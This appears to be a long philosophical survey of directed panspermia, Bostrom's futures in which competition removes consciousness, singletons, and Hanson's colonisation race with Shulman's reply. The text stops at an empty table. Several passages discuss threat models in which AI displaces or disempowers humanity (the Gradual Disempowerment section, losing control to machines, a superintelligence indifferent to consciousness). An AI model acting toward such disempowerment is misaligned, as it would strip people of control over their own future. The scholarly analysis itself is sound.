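The hope that seeded planets will develop civilisations fits badly with the argument that we must seed them in case humanity dies out. Sivula argues that only humans can do this, because another species as intelligent as ours might never evolve on Earth. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection rarely favours them, and even intelligent animals might never form a society that builds spacecraft. The same reasons apply to a seeded planet, where life would have to start from bacteria. Anyone who thinks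 no other civilisation would arise on Earth after our extinction should expect most seeded planets to have animals but no civilisation.

Even a planet that eventually produced a civilisation might have sentient animals for a very long time first. Sentient animals have lived on Earth for about half a billion years, and we still can't do much for most of them. The value of a civilisation that lasted for billions of years could outweigh the animals' suffering. But the civilisation could also fail to care about wild animals, or create new kinds of suffering, so a small chance of civilisation doesn't by itself make the expected value of seeding a planet positive.

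A mission could avoid the problem by choosing planets where microbes can live but animals never could. This would at least partly meet Mautner's goal of more living mass, and a welfarist would have no objection. But people who value only complex life would have no reason to go, and nobody could guarantee that evolution would stay within these limits for billions of years. Soryl and Sandberg describe the opposite idea, in which genetic changes could speed up evolution on a seeded planet about a thousandfold and eventually produce a diversity of life like Earth's. Any resulting suffering would also begin sooner.

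### Harming the life already there

The microbes might also land on a planet that already has life, where they could infect the native organisms or compete with them. Sivula compares the microbes to the rabbits and foxes that Europeans took to Australia. A mission meant to protect life could destroy the only other kind in the galaxy. Biocentrists would consider this a disaster, and so would welfarists if the native organisms were sentient.

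It is very hard to establish that a planet has no life. McKay, Davies and Worden point out that life might be too sparse to detect, or might not produce any of the gases we know to look for. Using a comet to deliver microbes is especially risky because its path is almost impossible to predict over long periods. After seeding a barren planet, it could contaminate an inhabited one.

Several precautions might help. A probe could examine the planet on arrival and abandon the mission if it found signs of life. Engineers might build a "kill switch" into the microbes to destroy them later, though someone or something would have to be there to use it. Microbes sent to newborn planets would be unlikely to meet native life, but they might prevent it from arising. Gros's oxygen planets would avoid this problem if he is right that life can't start on them. Universe Today's *Seeding the Milky Way with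 Life Using Genesis Missions* notes that proposals like his would conflict with the rules against contaminating other worlds if space agencies extended those rules beyond the Solar System.

The philosopher Tony Milligan would allow seeding if we knew that the bacteria posed no significant threat to life elsewhere. How sure we need to be would depend on our situation, so he might accept more risk if humanity seemed close to extinction. Sivula thinks technology could eventually address the concern about existing life well enough, and he considers suffering a more serious problem. Finding an empty planet would not solve that problem, because the suffering would come from the life we put there.

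A few philosophers would object to seeding even a planet that we knew was lifeless and would otherwise stay so. Holmes Rolston thinks that planets have an integrity of their own and that valuing the Earth while disvaluing Jupiter is a kind of chauvinism. In reply, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell asks us to imagine having to destroy either a planet with life or one without. He expects most of us to spare the one with life. That may show that living planets are worth more, but someone could agree and still think we should leave lifeless ones alone.

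### Should we wait?

Soryl and Sandberg recommend a temporary moratorium on seeding other planets. They compare a biocentric view, which favours seeding because it makes life more abundant and protects it from extinction on Earth, with a welfarist view, on which it is good to create sentient beings only if they will live good lives. Sandberg writes in his essay that he leans towards one view and Soryl towards the other, without saying which. But they agree that we should wait, because we don't know which view is right, we can't predict what would evolve, and we might be unable to undo the result.

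A seeded planet would be very hard to clear of life. The people who seeded it would have chosen the toughest organisms they could find, and by the time anyone learned that animals had evolved and were suffering, life might have spread through every ocean and several kilometres of rock. If we don't seed a planet now, we can usually still do so later. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* treats this difference as a reason not to seed planets unless the case for doing so is extremely strong.

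But we can launch later only if we are still here. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of not surviving the next century. To see how this affects the decision, suppose that a launch would be worth either +100 or −100, and that a century of research would tell us which. Let *q* be the probability that it would be good. Then:

- the expected value of launching now is 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*), or 200*q* − 100;
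- the expected value of waiting is 5/6 × 100*q*, or about 83*q*, because we launch only if we survive and the news is good.

Launching now is better only if *q* is above 6/7, or about 86%. Someone who was 70% sure that seeding would be good should wait, even with a one-in-six chance of losing the opportunity forever. This result assumes that research would settle the question. If we learned nothing in the century, waiting would only add the risk of extinction, and launching now would be better whenever *q* was above 50%.

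The insurance is also less valuable over the next few centuries than it may seem, because most disasters that killed every human would probably spare much of the other life on Earth. That life would lose its chance to outlast the planet, but a welfarist has no reason to hurry to prevent this unless the life we sent would be worth living.

Soryl and Sandberg also calculate a loss from delay that is unrelated to extinction. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, about three galaxies move permanently out of our reach every year, and with them about a billion potentially habitable planets. Billions of galaxies remain within reach, and the ones we are losing are so distant that only a craft travelling at almost the speed of light could have reached them. A comet would need 40,000 years to cover the distance to even the nearest stars. The stars of our own galaxy are not receding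 from us in this way, so waiting a century would not put the first missions' targets out of reach.

One compromise would be to prepare the probes now and launch them only if extinction seemed close. Soryl and Sandberg's proposed moratorium would rule this out, since it covers developing the technology as well as using it. They worry about the lack of global coordination, and a fleet of finished probes would make that problem worse. One group's restraint would achieve little unless the others also held back. If seeding is a mistake, and twenty groups each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do it, there is a 64% chance that at least one launches.

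Sivula similarly concluded in 2022 that humanity should abstain for now and do more research. In *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) still finds compelling reasons to use directed panspermia to safeguard life, but argues for caution because the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad. Soryl and Sandberg would end their moratorium once we can predict the long-term outcomes well enough to make an ethically robust decision. We may never be able to predict billions of years of evolution on a planet we have never visited, in which case the moratorium would never end. A welfarist who fears a planet full of suffering could accept that, but a biocentrist could reasonably ask for a condition that we might one day meet.

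## Bostrom's futures in which competition removes consciousness

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asks how further evolution might change an existing civilisation. He worries that competition could favour members who feel less, or enjoy less, until nobody was left whose life was worth much.

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has already led from unconscious cells to creatures with minds and culture. He replies that this past success may have been luck. Suppose that life died out before producing intelligent beings on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Every intelligent observer would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken record of progress, so our own record doesn't show that progress is usual. Even if the rise of minds was nearly inevitable,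 the conditions that favoured them might not last, and most of Bostrom's paper is about this possibility.

### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

The first of his two scenarios begins with uploads. An upload is a hypothetical mind run on a computer as an emulation of a particular brain. Engineers would freeze the brain, slice it, scan the slices, map every neuron and connection, and run a model of the whole on a powerful enough computer. Bostrom imagines what might follow:

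1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that handle particular tasks, and to connect them to parts of other minds.
3. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread.
4. Uploads find it cheaper to hire a specialist arithmetic module than to keep their own skill at sums. They do the same with language, and finally with decisions, which they leave to an executive module that reads their goals and manages their assets.
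5. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient than the others, who gradually replace them.

Eventually there might be no complete minds, only modules and huge networks of modules. Bostrom doubts these would matter for their own sake, because we don't think similar things matter today. Most people assume that a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of the people in it. We don't think it is wrong to erase a piece of computer code, or that a surgeon harms anyone by removing the part of a patient's brain that causes epilepsy.

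Bostrom concedes that outsourcing might stop early. A mathematics module might have to fit so closely with the language and executive modules that the most efficient unit would be roughly a human mind. But human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurology, and uploads would not have those limits.

The scenario also depends on a step that Bostrom doesn't spell out. An upload who hires an arithmetic module may be as conscious as a person with a calculator. Consciousness disappears only if uploads also give up whatever produces it, and competition gives them a reason to do that only if the same work takes fewer resources without it.

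The phrase "Disneyland with no children" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He presented a society without conscious beings as an extreme case in the passage, which Slate Star Codex quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

### Drudgery, and incomes near subsistence

In Bostrom's second scenario, workers may still be conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive labour. People enjoy jokes, love, games, art, sex, conversation and friendship for their own sake because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the fittest workers might lack such tastes and care only about improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

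People in rich countries have more leisure and comfort than their ancestors did, which may make this seem far-fetched. Bostrom explains the difference by saying that human nature is out of evolutionary equilibrium, because our desires suited an earlier world. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any man wants to. Many couples have fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stood still for long enough, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture could produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman.

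Human biology also slows population growth, because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for about two centuries. Uploads could remove the biological limit on population growth, because a copy is an adult immediately and the population could double within days.

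Suppose that the economy doubled every month, which no real economy has ever done, and uploads doubled every week. After a year, output would be 4,096 times as large, but there would be about 4.5 million billion times as many uploads. Average income would fall to about a trillionth of its original level. In practice, copying would slow long before that, when a new copy could no longer earn enough to pay for its computing. Incomes would then stay close to subsistence. A welfare programme that promised every copy an income would go bankrupt. Settling space would only postpone the problem, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light would gain resources in proportion to a fixed power of the time elapsed, which exponential copying eventually outgrows.

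Even if only some uploads wanted copies of themselves, they and their copies would soon make up most of the population. A subsistence income need not mean misery, and engineers might build minds that were content with very little. But uploads would no longer have income to spare. An upload that cared only for work could pay for its hardware, while one that spent a tenth of its income on music could not.

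### Would play survive as a signal?

People danced and told jokes long before they were rich, and many animals also do things with no obvious practical use. Biologists often explain this behaviour as a costly signal. A large tail is a burden that only a fit peacock can bear, so a peahen can rely on it as a sign of fitness. If humour, art and perhaps consciousness work this way, advanced minds might keep them to prove their quality to one another.

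Bostrom can't rule out that worthwhile costly displays would survive, but he gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves don't need mates. Advanced minds might also be able to prove their quality with fewer resources. A professional lender today looks at bank statements rather than the borrower's watch, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Finally, a costly display may have no value in itself. Bostrom wonders whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. At potlatch ceremonies on the American Northwest coast, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying great wealth.

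Auditing might not replace every display, because rivals may refuse to let anyone read their code. But the signalling reply has a problem that Bostrom doesn't mention. A peacock's tail impresses a peahen whether or not the peacock feels anything. Similarly, if future agents had to compose brilliant music to win contracts, that would explain why the music survived, but the agents might still feel nothing while making it.

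### Taxes, subsidies and a single world power

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agent" for an agent that keeps consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Other agents could outcompete eudaemonic agents in two senses. Eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, which Bostrom also calls a disaster. Strong property rights might protect what they already owned, but more efficient rivals would reach unclaimed space first, in the sort of race the economist Robin Hanson has modelled. A narrow welfarist need not regret the second outcome, but on the total view it could be nearly as bad as the first.

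One remedy is to prevent the dangerous agents from arising. Uploads could check each copy against the original to eliminate random mutations. But minds also change by learning, improving themselves and exchanging modules, and nobody could foresee all the results. Only a completely static society could rule out dangerous changes. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Prevention would require removing them from the population first, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to do that.

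He therefore proposes to change which agents are fit. Every society already does this to some extent, because its laws help determine who prospers. Banning outsourcing would be expensive, since many tasks are best done that way, so Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conscious worker earns 90 from a computer on which unconscious modules could earn 100. A 10% tax on the modules' earnings would make the two equally profitable, and a subsidy would then make the conscious worker more profitable. Modules would still do the jobs they were much better at. Bostrom doesn't object to this, because unconscious robots might leave eudaemonic agents richer overall.

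Bostrom doubts that people who value eudaemonic lives could preserve them just by paying for them. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others or lobby for unfair laws. Some eudaemonic agents, or their descendants, might gradually lose their values, without as many other agents gaining them. The survival of such lives into the distant future is also a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that their own contribution makes hardly any difference, so they spend their money on something else.

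A single country could not solve the problem with taxes. If two powers start at equal size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it subsidises art and leisure, the first will be about nine thousand times as large as the second after a thousand years. Competition between powers brings back the pressure that taxes had removed within one of them, and a power that expected to fall behind might abandon its subsidies straight away.

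Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, so it has no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It could keep distant colonies loyal by sending only settlers who wanted to obey its basic laws and would give their descendants the same desire.

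Bostrom says that we don't know whether evolution leads to either scenario by default, and that we have no strong reason to assume it does or doesn't. He treats whether anyone should now promote a singleton as a separate question.

### Does consciousness pay its way?

The first scenario depends on whether consciousness hinders reproduction more than it helps, and even a small effect either way could decide the outcome. Suppose that one upload in a million is unconscious, and that its line grows 1% more than the others in each generation. Unconscious uploads would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which would take less than four years if a generation lasted a day. If consciousness gave the 1% advantage instead, unconscious uploads would become rarer at the same rate.

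Effective accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, think conscious intelligence has an advantage over "zombie" intelligence, which has no experience. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says nobody needs to worry about zombie forms of higher intelligence, because it predicts they would be at "a thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". It also suggests that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale.

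The notes contain no experiment, calculation or example to support the prediction. They also use "conscious" and "higher-level" interchangeably. A more intelligent system may well beat a less intelligent one, but that doesn't show that a conscious system would beat an equally intelligent zombie. The idea of a threshold doesn't help much either, because Bostrom's modules could each be too small to reach it. And according to the notes themselves, competition should favour large organisations of many agents, yet most people assume such organisations are not conscious.

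In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that consciousness will, by contrast, probably prove "entirely unnecessary from the standpoint of efficiency". The chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human player by estimating its chances of winning, and it would not have played better if engineers had made it feel pleasure and pain. Yudkowsky and Soares think pleasure and pain are a roundabout way to steer behaviour that happened to evolve before deliberation.

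*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* gives more examples. Fireflies make light with their own enzymes, while anglerfish rely on bacteria, and engineers use neither method. A robot's arm works without the blood that ours needs. Similarly, a machine could investigate something surprising without feeling curious. The paper also cites AIXI, an idealised reasoner that Marcus Hutter defined in a single equation. In theory it could solve an enormous range of problems, and no step in the equation seems to involve experience.

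These examples show that a system can perform some demanding tasks without consciousness, but they are weaker evidence about efficiency. Deep Blue only played chess. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the stock market, which predicts companies' fortunes without being conscious, but many of its traders are conscious. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so it doesn't show which method is most efficient when computing power is limited. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that consciousness might serve some subtler function that the equation doesn't capture.

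They call their view "just a guess" and allow that some very deep kind of thinking might be conscious in its most efficient form. But a machine whose goal was to make tiny titanium cubes would probably need that kind of thinking for only a small part of its work. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at well under 50%. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they add that the argument of their book doesn't depend on the guess.

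Theories of consciousness give each side some support. Most scientific accounts describe consciousness as a kind of information processing, and many researchers, though not all, regard it as an adaptation that helps animals to perceive, remember and decide, according to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025). If they are right, consciousness is useful, but engineered minds might do the same tasks without it, just as cars move on wheels instead of legs.

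Whether competition would remove consciousness depends largely on which theory of consciousness is true. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) includes two well-known theories in its survey. On global workspace theory, we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. An efficient mind with many specialists might need such a workspace and therefore be conscious, but Bostrom's modules might manage with private exchanges between buyers and sellers. On integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, not on what the system does. A conscious machine and an unconscious one could then do identical work, and customers would choose whichever was cheaper. Other theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. If so, uploads would never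 be conscious, and consciousness would be lost at the first step of Bostrom's scenario.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that for any mental function, we can ask why it doesn't happen without experience. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) suggests that vision might happen without experience but feeling could not, because feeling is an inherently conscious function. If this is right, any competitor that needed feelings would be conscious. But a successful competitor might not need feelings. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, chose its moves using a numerical score.

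Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that animals needed awareness because of reflexes they had inherited. A small Jurassic mammal planning its route along a branch might picture a predator at the far end, using some of the same brain circuits with which it would see a real one. Those circuits can also trigger an automatic burst of fear. Unless the animal could tell the imagined predator from a real one, it would react to dangers that didn't exist. A designed machine need not have such reflexes, so Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that it could reach any level of intelligence without this kind of awareness.

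They use "experiential awareness" to mean an ability to identify the here and now and distinguish it from the past. They take no position on whether this ability involves subjective experience. A computer program could mark some data as real and other data as imagined without feeling anything. Their account therefore plausibly explains why animals keep track of the present, but it doesn't show what experience itself contributes. Williams (2025), in *Qualia & Natural Selection*, treats the role of experience as an open question and works out formal conditions that would have to hold for selection on physical structure to have consistent effects on experience. Even if those conditions hold in brains, they may fail in minds with a very different structure.

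Today's language models are a better test than Deep Blue because they can do so many different things. If they are unconscious, as most researchers seem to think, a great deal of general ability doesn't require experience. But the matter is not settled. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a concept into the processing of Anthropic's language model Claude. Claude reported an intrusive thought before it had written anything about the concept. This suggests that a model can monitor some of its own states, though a machine might do this without feeling anything. In earlier work, models endorsed the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" with 90–95% consistency, but this is weak evidence because they had learned from text by people, who say such things.

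None of this justifies confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's guess, but they do give examples of competence that apparently involves no experience. The accelerationist notes give no example of a zombie losing to an equally able conscious rival. Bostrom's argument requires only that consciousness might not survive competition, and the evidence gives no good reason to reject that possibility.

### Giving up a little at a time

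The blogger Peter McCluskey replied to Bostrom on Bayesian Investor in 2017 that he did not fear a zombie apocalypse. Since people disagree about what matters in a mind, he calls it X. He expects that people who really cared about X would usually refuse any single identifiable step that would make a mind lose it. If they didn't refuse, perhaps X was never very important to them. He compares such people to those who thought cameras stole their souls but forgot the worry once cameras became useful.

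McCluskey finds it harder to see how people would resist losing X in millions of tiny steps. Suppose someone has a million features worth caring about and can repeatedly give up one in exchange for twice as much of all the others. He might let a satellite system navigate for him, then let an AI write his blog. Each trade looks excellent. If he valued a future by multiplying the number of copies by the number of valuable features in each, he would keep trading until only two features were left. To stop earlier, he would have to care about how the features fit together in a whole life.

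Agreements to prevent this would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to be able to examine almost any piece of software and understand its shortcuts. But McCluskey thinks the rules need not be perfect. Most laws aim to keep crime at a tolerable level, and authorities could perhaps ignore agents without X until they became common. How long they could wait depends on how much of an advantage those agents have. If altering an existing upload to remove X made it only slightly more efficient, the authorities would have plenty of time to react. If minds lost X when they uploaded, the unconscious copies would multiply much faster than human beings, and the authorities would have to act early and harshly.

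McCluskey worries less about the future of endless drudgery, because engineers could design minds that enjoyed their work. The work may also end. Once people had turned all the local matter into efficient computers and sent out the best possible set of probes, they would have nothing useful left to do and could devote everything to fun. McCluskey admits that this could fail if hostile neighbours made constant defence necessary, or if the capacity for fun took a few resources to maintain and lineages without it became more common over many generations.

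Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, is more pessimistic. He expects competition among minds that can edit themselves to strip away love, family, art and everything else that isn't as productive as possible. The remaining agents might be tiny and very fast, and act almost entirely on reflex. A region full of them would look to an outsider more like a strange new kind of physics than an economy.

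Alexander finds one faint hope in comparing this economy to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. Elaborate patterns can arise in the grid, and some of them copy themselves. Patterns in economic activity might do the same, then evolve and eventually become intelligent. They would not make the economy less efficient, because each agent would still be doing the most profitable thing. Alexander says that the post descends into "total crackpottery" and that he should have written half of it as science fiction. His idea is coherent, since we too are made of mindless atoms, but it gives no reason to expect such minds or to think that they would be happy. He also sees that they might develop the same technology, compete in the same way and lose everything again.

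### When competition would decide the future

Bostrom and Alexander describe what uncontrolled competition might do, but competition may not remain uncontrolled. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers the conditions under which it would. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The future Bostrom describes, in which consciousness disappears, is a particularly extreme example, though an evolutionary future need not be bad.

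The rise of farming may be a real example of competition making lives worse. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. No one decided on this change, and no one at the time could have organised the world to prevent it.

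Assadi identifies three things that might prevent an evolutionary future:

- a world government that could ban practices which bring an advantage but lead somewhere unwanted;
- coordination among separate powers that was strong enough to do the same;
- a large and lasting advantage for defence, so that a group could ignore its competitors without losing control of its own future.

The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, coordinated on a small scale in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the system themselves. The most isolated hunter-gatherers once had the third kind of protection, because farmers lacked ships that could reach their islands.

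If competition would decide the future whenever all three were missing, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Suppose these chances are 70%, 60% and 70%. Their product is about 29%, which we should reduce to allow for the chance that human beings die out or lose control to machines first. If the three chances were equal, we would have to be almost 80% sure of each safeguard in turn to get the product below 1%. Assadi wants to show that people who dismiss the possibility must have confident beliefs about world politics in the distant future. He doesn't defend any particular numbers.

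Bostrom's remedy seems to cover some of what Assadi calls coordination, because his definition of a singleton includes a permanent alliance or a moral code that people everywhere enforced. The defensive advantage is a separate remedy, because if one planet could safely ignore the rest, its inhabitants could keep their music and leisure without a singleton. They would still lose the unclaimed parts of space, which Bostrom would also count as a disaster.

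Competition might displace people without uploads or a sudden AI takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers earn about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that didn't. States that relied on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

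Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that resemble Bostrom's two senses of outcompeting. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even become richer, while almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues warn that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

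The paper is about human influence, so the outcomes it describes need not be worthless in Bostrom's sense. If the machines that displaced us were conscious and lived well, a welfarist might think the future very good, though terrible for the people they displaced. If the machines were unconscious, the relative version would leave a few contented people surrounded by machinery that benefited nobody. The same economic pressures could produce either result, and we could not tell which from ordinary growth figures.

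### The dangers of a singleton

Bostrom warns that a singleton could become a permanent, global and oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a regime might last because its subjects would have no outside world to compare it with, and its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. The rulers could forbid change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. Robin Hanson suggests that a world government without competitors might also decay, as old firms and legal systems often do.

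For a welfarist, a cruel singleton would be worse than the Disneyland, because a tyranny over trillions of miserable people is bad and not merely worthless. Suppose that a good future is worth 100, an empty one 0 and a permanent tyranny −200. If there is a 30% chance of a good future without a singleton and a 70% chance of an empty one, the expected value is 30. A singleton that would prove either good or tyrannical has a higher expected value only if its chance of being good is above about 77%. If the worst it could do were to leave the universe empty, any chance above 30% would be enough.

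Even well-meaning rulers might protect the wrong minds. To tax unconscious agents and subsidise conscious ones, they would need a theory of consciousness, and present theories disagree about whether an upload could feel anything. In a divided world, different societies might act on different theories, and some might be right. A singleton that chose the wrong theory could fill every galaxy it reached with unconscious agents that it subsidised because it believed they were conscious, and it would have no rivals from whose example it might learn of its mistake.

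Enforcement would add to the danger of tyranny, because a government able to check any mind's code for forbidden shortcuts could also check it for forbidden opinions. Assadi thinks promoting coordination among separate powers may be more promising than promoting a world government, about which he advises great caution. How strong the authority would have to be depends again on how much consciousness reduces a mind's efficiency. If consciousness slowed a mind by a hundredth of a percent, light taxes and occasional inspections might be enough to protect it. But if it halved a mind's output, nearly everyone would be tempted to cheat, and only a government with frightening powers could stop them.

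## Hanson's colonisation race and Shulman's reply

Bostrom feared that agents who care about conscious life would lose unclaimed space to faster rivals, even if they kept everything they already owned. How much they would lose depends on how the race works. Robin Hanson built the best-known model of such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In 2012 Carl Shulman replied that patient settlers who wanted to create good lives could keep up with those who wanted only to expand.

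Hanson imagines spacecraft, which he calls seeds, landing at oases, meaning stars or other places rich in matter and energy. A seed grows into a colony that launches new seeds. He assumes that nothing can travel faster than light and that technology has stopped improving, so latecomers can't overtake the frontier with a better engine. Colonists have different values, or their values mutate, and each colony decides for itself what to do. Whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it, because it would be hard to enforce a claim to an empty star against strangers arriving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

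Under these conditions, a race can develop even if most people don't want one. Some colonists may stop to compose operas or look after their star, but they fall behind, and after enough generations everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who kept moving.

### How the fastest colonists behave

Colonists choose how long to stay at an oasis, how many seeds to launch, how fast and how far to send them, and how tough to make them. Let R(s) be the resources that a colony can spend on seeds after staying for a time s, and C the cost of one seed. The colony then launches R(s)/C seeds. If A seeds have to set out for one to arrive, the expected number of survivors is

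G = R(s) / (C × A)

A seed that flies a distance x at speed v takes x/v to arrive, so the time from one landing to the next is s + x/v. Hanson also includes the time needed to stop. The frontier advances at a speed of x / (s + x/v). The winning strategy makes this speed as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more, since a lineage with a lower G dies out.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Seeds travel at half the speed of light, and half of those still in flight fail every ten light years. The distance is how far away a batch must start for an average of one seed to survive the trip.

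| Stay at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance flown | Flight time | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 16 | 40 light years | 80 years | 31% of light speed |
| 100 years | 1,024 | 100 light years | 200 years | 33% of light speed |
| 200 years | 4,096 | 120 light years | 240 years | 27% of light speed |

Colonists who leave after 50 years have too few seeds to risk a long flight. Growth slows in the second century, so waiting through it adds only another 20 light years, and the winners leave after the first century.

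They could instead aim their 1,024 seeds at stars 50 light years away, where 32 would arrive. Their numbers would grow, but their frontier would move at only 25% of light speed, and bolder colonists would leave them behind. If they aimed at stars 110 light years away, only half a seed would arrive on average. Hanson's main result is that at a stable frontier, an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another, so the enormous growth at each oasis only makes up for the enormous losses between oases.

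Tough seeds are therefore very valuable. If seeds fail at a constant rate per light year, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that fail half as often. Under the same assumption, colonists don't launch until their local growth begins to slow. Hanson infers that descendants with these preferences would stay in the Solar System until economic growth, which has tended to speed up over history, started to slow.

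### What the frontier burns and what it leaves

Bad luck makes most lineages fall behind. They find the best oases occupied, settle for worse ones and stay longer at each, but they inherit their ancestors' preferences and keep chasing the frontier. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which turns the easy kindling to ash and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Spent mines, launchers and the remains of failed seeds lie behind the frontier, and hardly anyone lives among them.

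The resources that take longest to use may be most of the total. Hanson was partly trying to explain why the sky looks unused if aliens have already passed this way. He cites a survey of 230 nearby stars which found that matter around each one intercepted less than 1% of its light. He suggests that capturing most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take too long for colonists in a hurry.

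The paper doesn't estimate what share of all resources the race would consume, and the share could be tiny. A colony that captured all the light of a star like the Sun for a thousand years before launching would use about one five-millionth of the star's remaining light. Most of the fuel for worthwhile lives would remain, so such a region would be worthless to a welfarist mainly because nobody had stayed to live there.

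Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of settlers with different preferences could follow the first wave and use what the first settlers left unused. A later wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would have covered less than half the volume. That volume could still contain an immense number of stars. Hanson lists these slower waves among the most serious omissions from his model.

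### Colonists who stay behind

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) described life near the frontier a million years from now. He put at least a 5% chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. The frontier is still tough and wasteful. Colonists grow as fast as they can, neglect what happens to an oasis after their seeds leave, and devote little to luxuries. But he says they can still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, so their lives need not be worthless even though the frontier wastes resources.

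The essay also argues that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while spending a tiny fraction of its resources on colonists who stay put. If a few remained at every oasis, or even at a few scattered ones, they would soon develop the whole region. Hanson says this would turn the regions far behind the frontier from "dead and empty to lively and full".

The earlier example shows how little this might slow colonisation. If each colony set aside the resources for one seed in 1,024 for people who want to stay, but otherwise followed the winning strategy, its frontier would move about 0.005% more slowly. On a 300,000-year journey across a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, it would arrive about 14 years late.

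Selection at the frontier would work only weakly against leaving anyone behind. Hanson concludes that what the interior was like would depend on what the early colonists happened to leave there, which is hard to predict. They might leave people who wanted families and gardens, or machines without those desires.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and create much less welfare, or even negative welfare. One might expect the Locusts to take nearly everything, since any time the Eudaimonians spend creating happiness delays their next launch.

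Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can postpone the happiness. They travel and build as fast as the Locusts until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then spend resources on good lives. Until then, the two sides' probes differ only in their instructions about what to do afterwards.

He estimates how much that instruction would slow them down:

- A probe able to build more probes at its destination needs an AI system, maps and a vast technical library. The extra instruction might increase its stored data by one part in a billion.
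- Data storage is only a small part of the probe. Engines, factories and shielding could outweigh it, and take longer to build, by several orders of magnitude.
- The instruction might therefore slow travel by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts covered ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days.

These numbers are guesses, so it is worth asking how wrong they could be. Suppose that the two civilisations start ten light years apart, fly at almost the speed of light through space that isn't expanding, and keep whatever they reach first. The Eudaimonians win a distant star only if they live closer to it by more than their accumulated delay. Living closer never saves them more than ten years. If *e* is the fraction by which they are slower, *r* the distance to the star and *D* the distance between the two homes, their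 share of the stars at that distance is

(1 − *er*/*D*) / 2

and it falls to zero when *er* reaches *D*. Adding up every star within ten billion light years gives these totals.

| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Delay after ten billion light years | Their share of all the stars |
|---|---|---|
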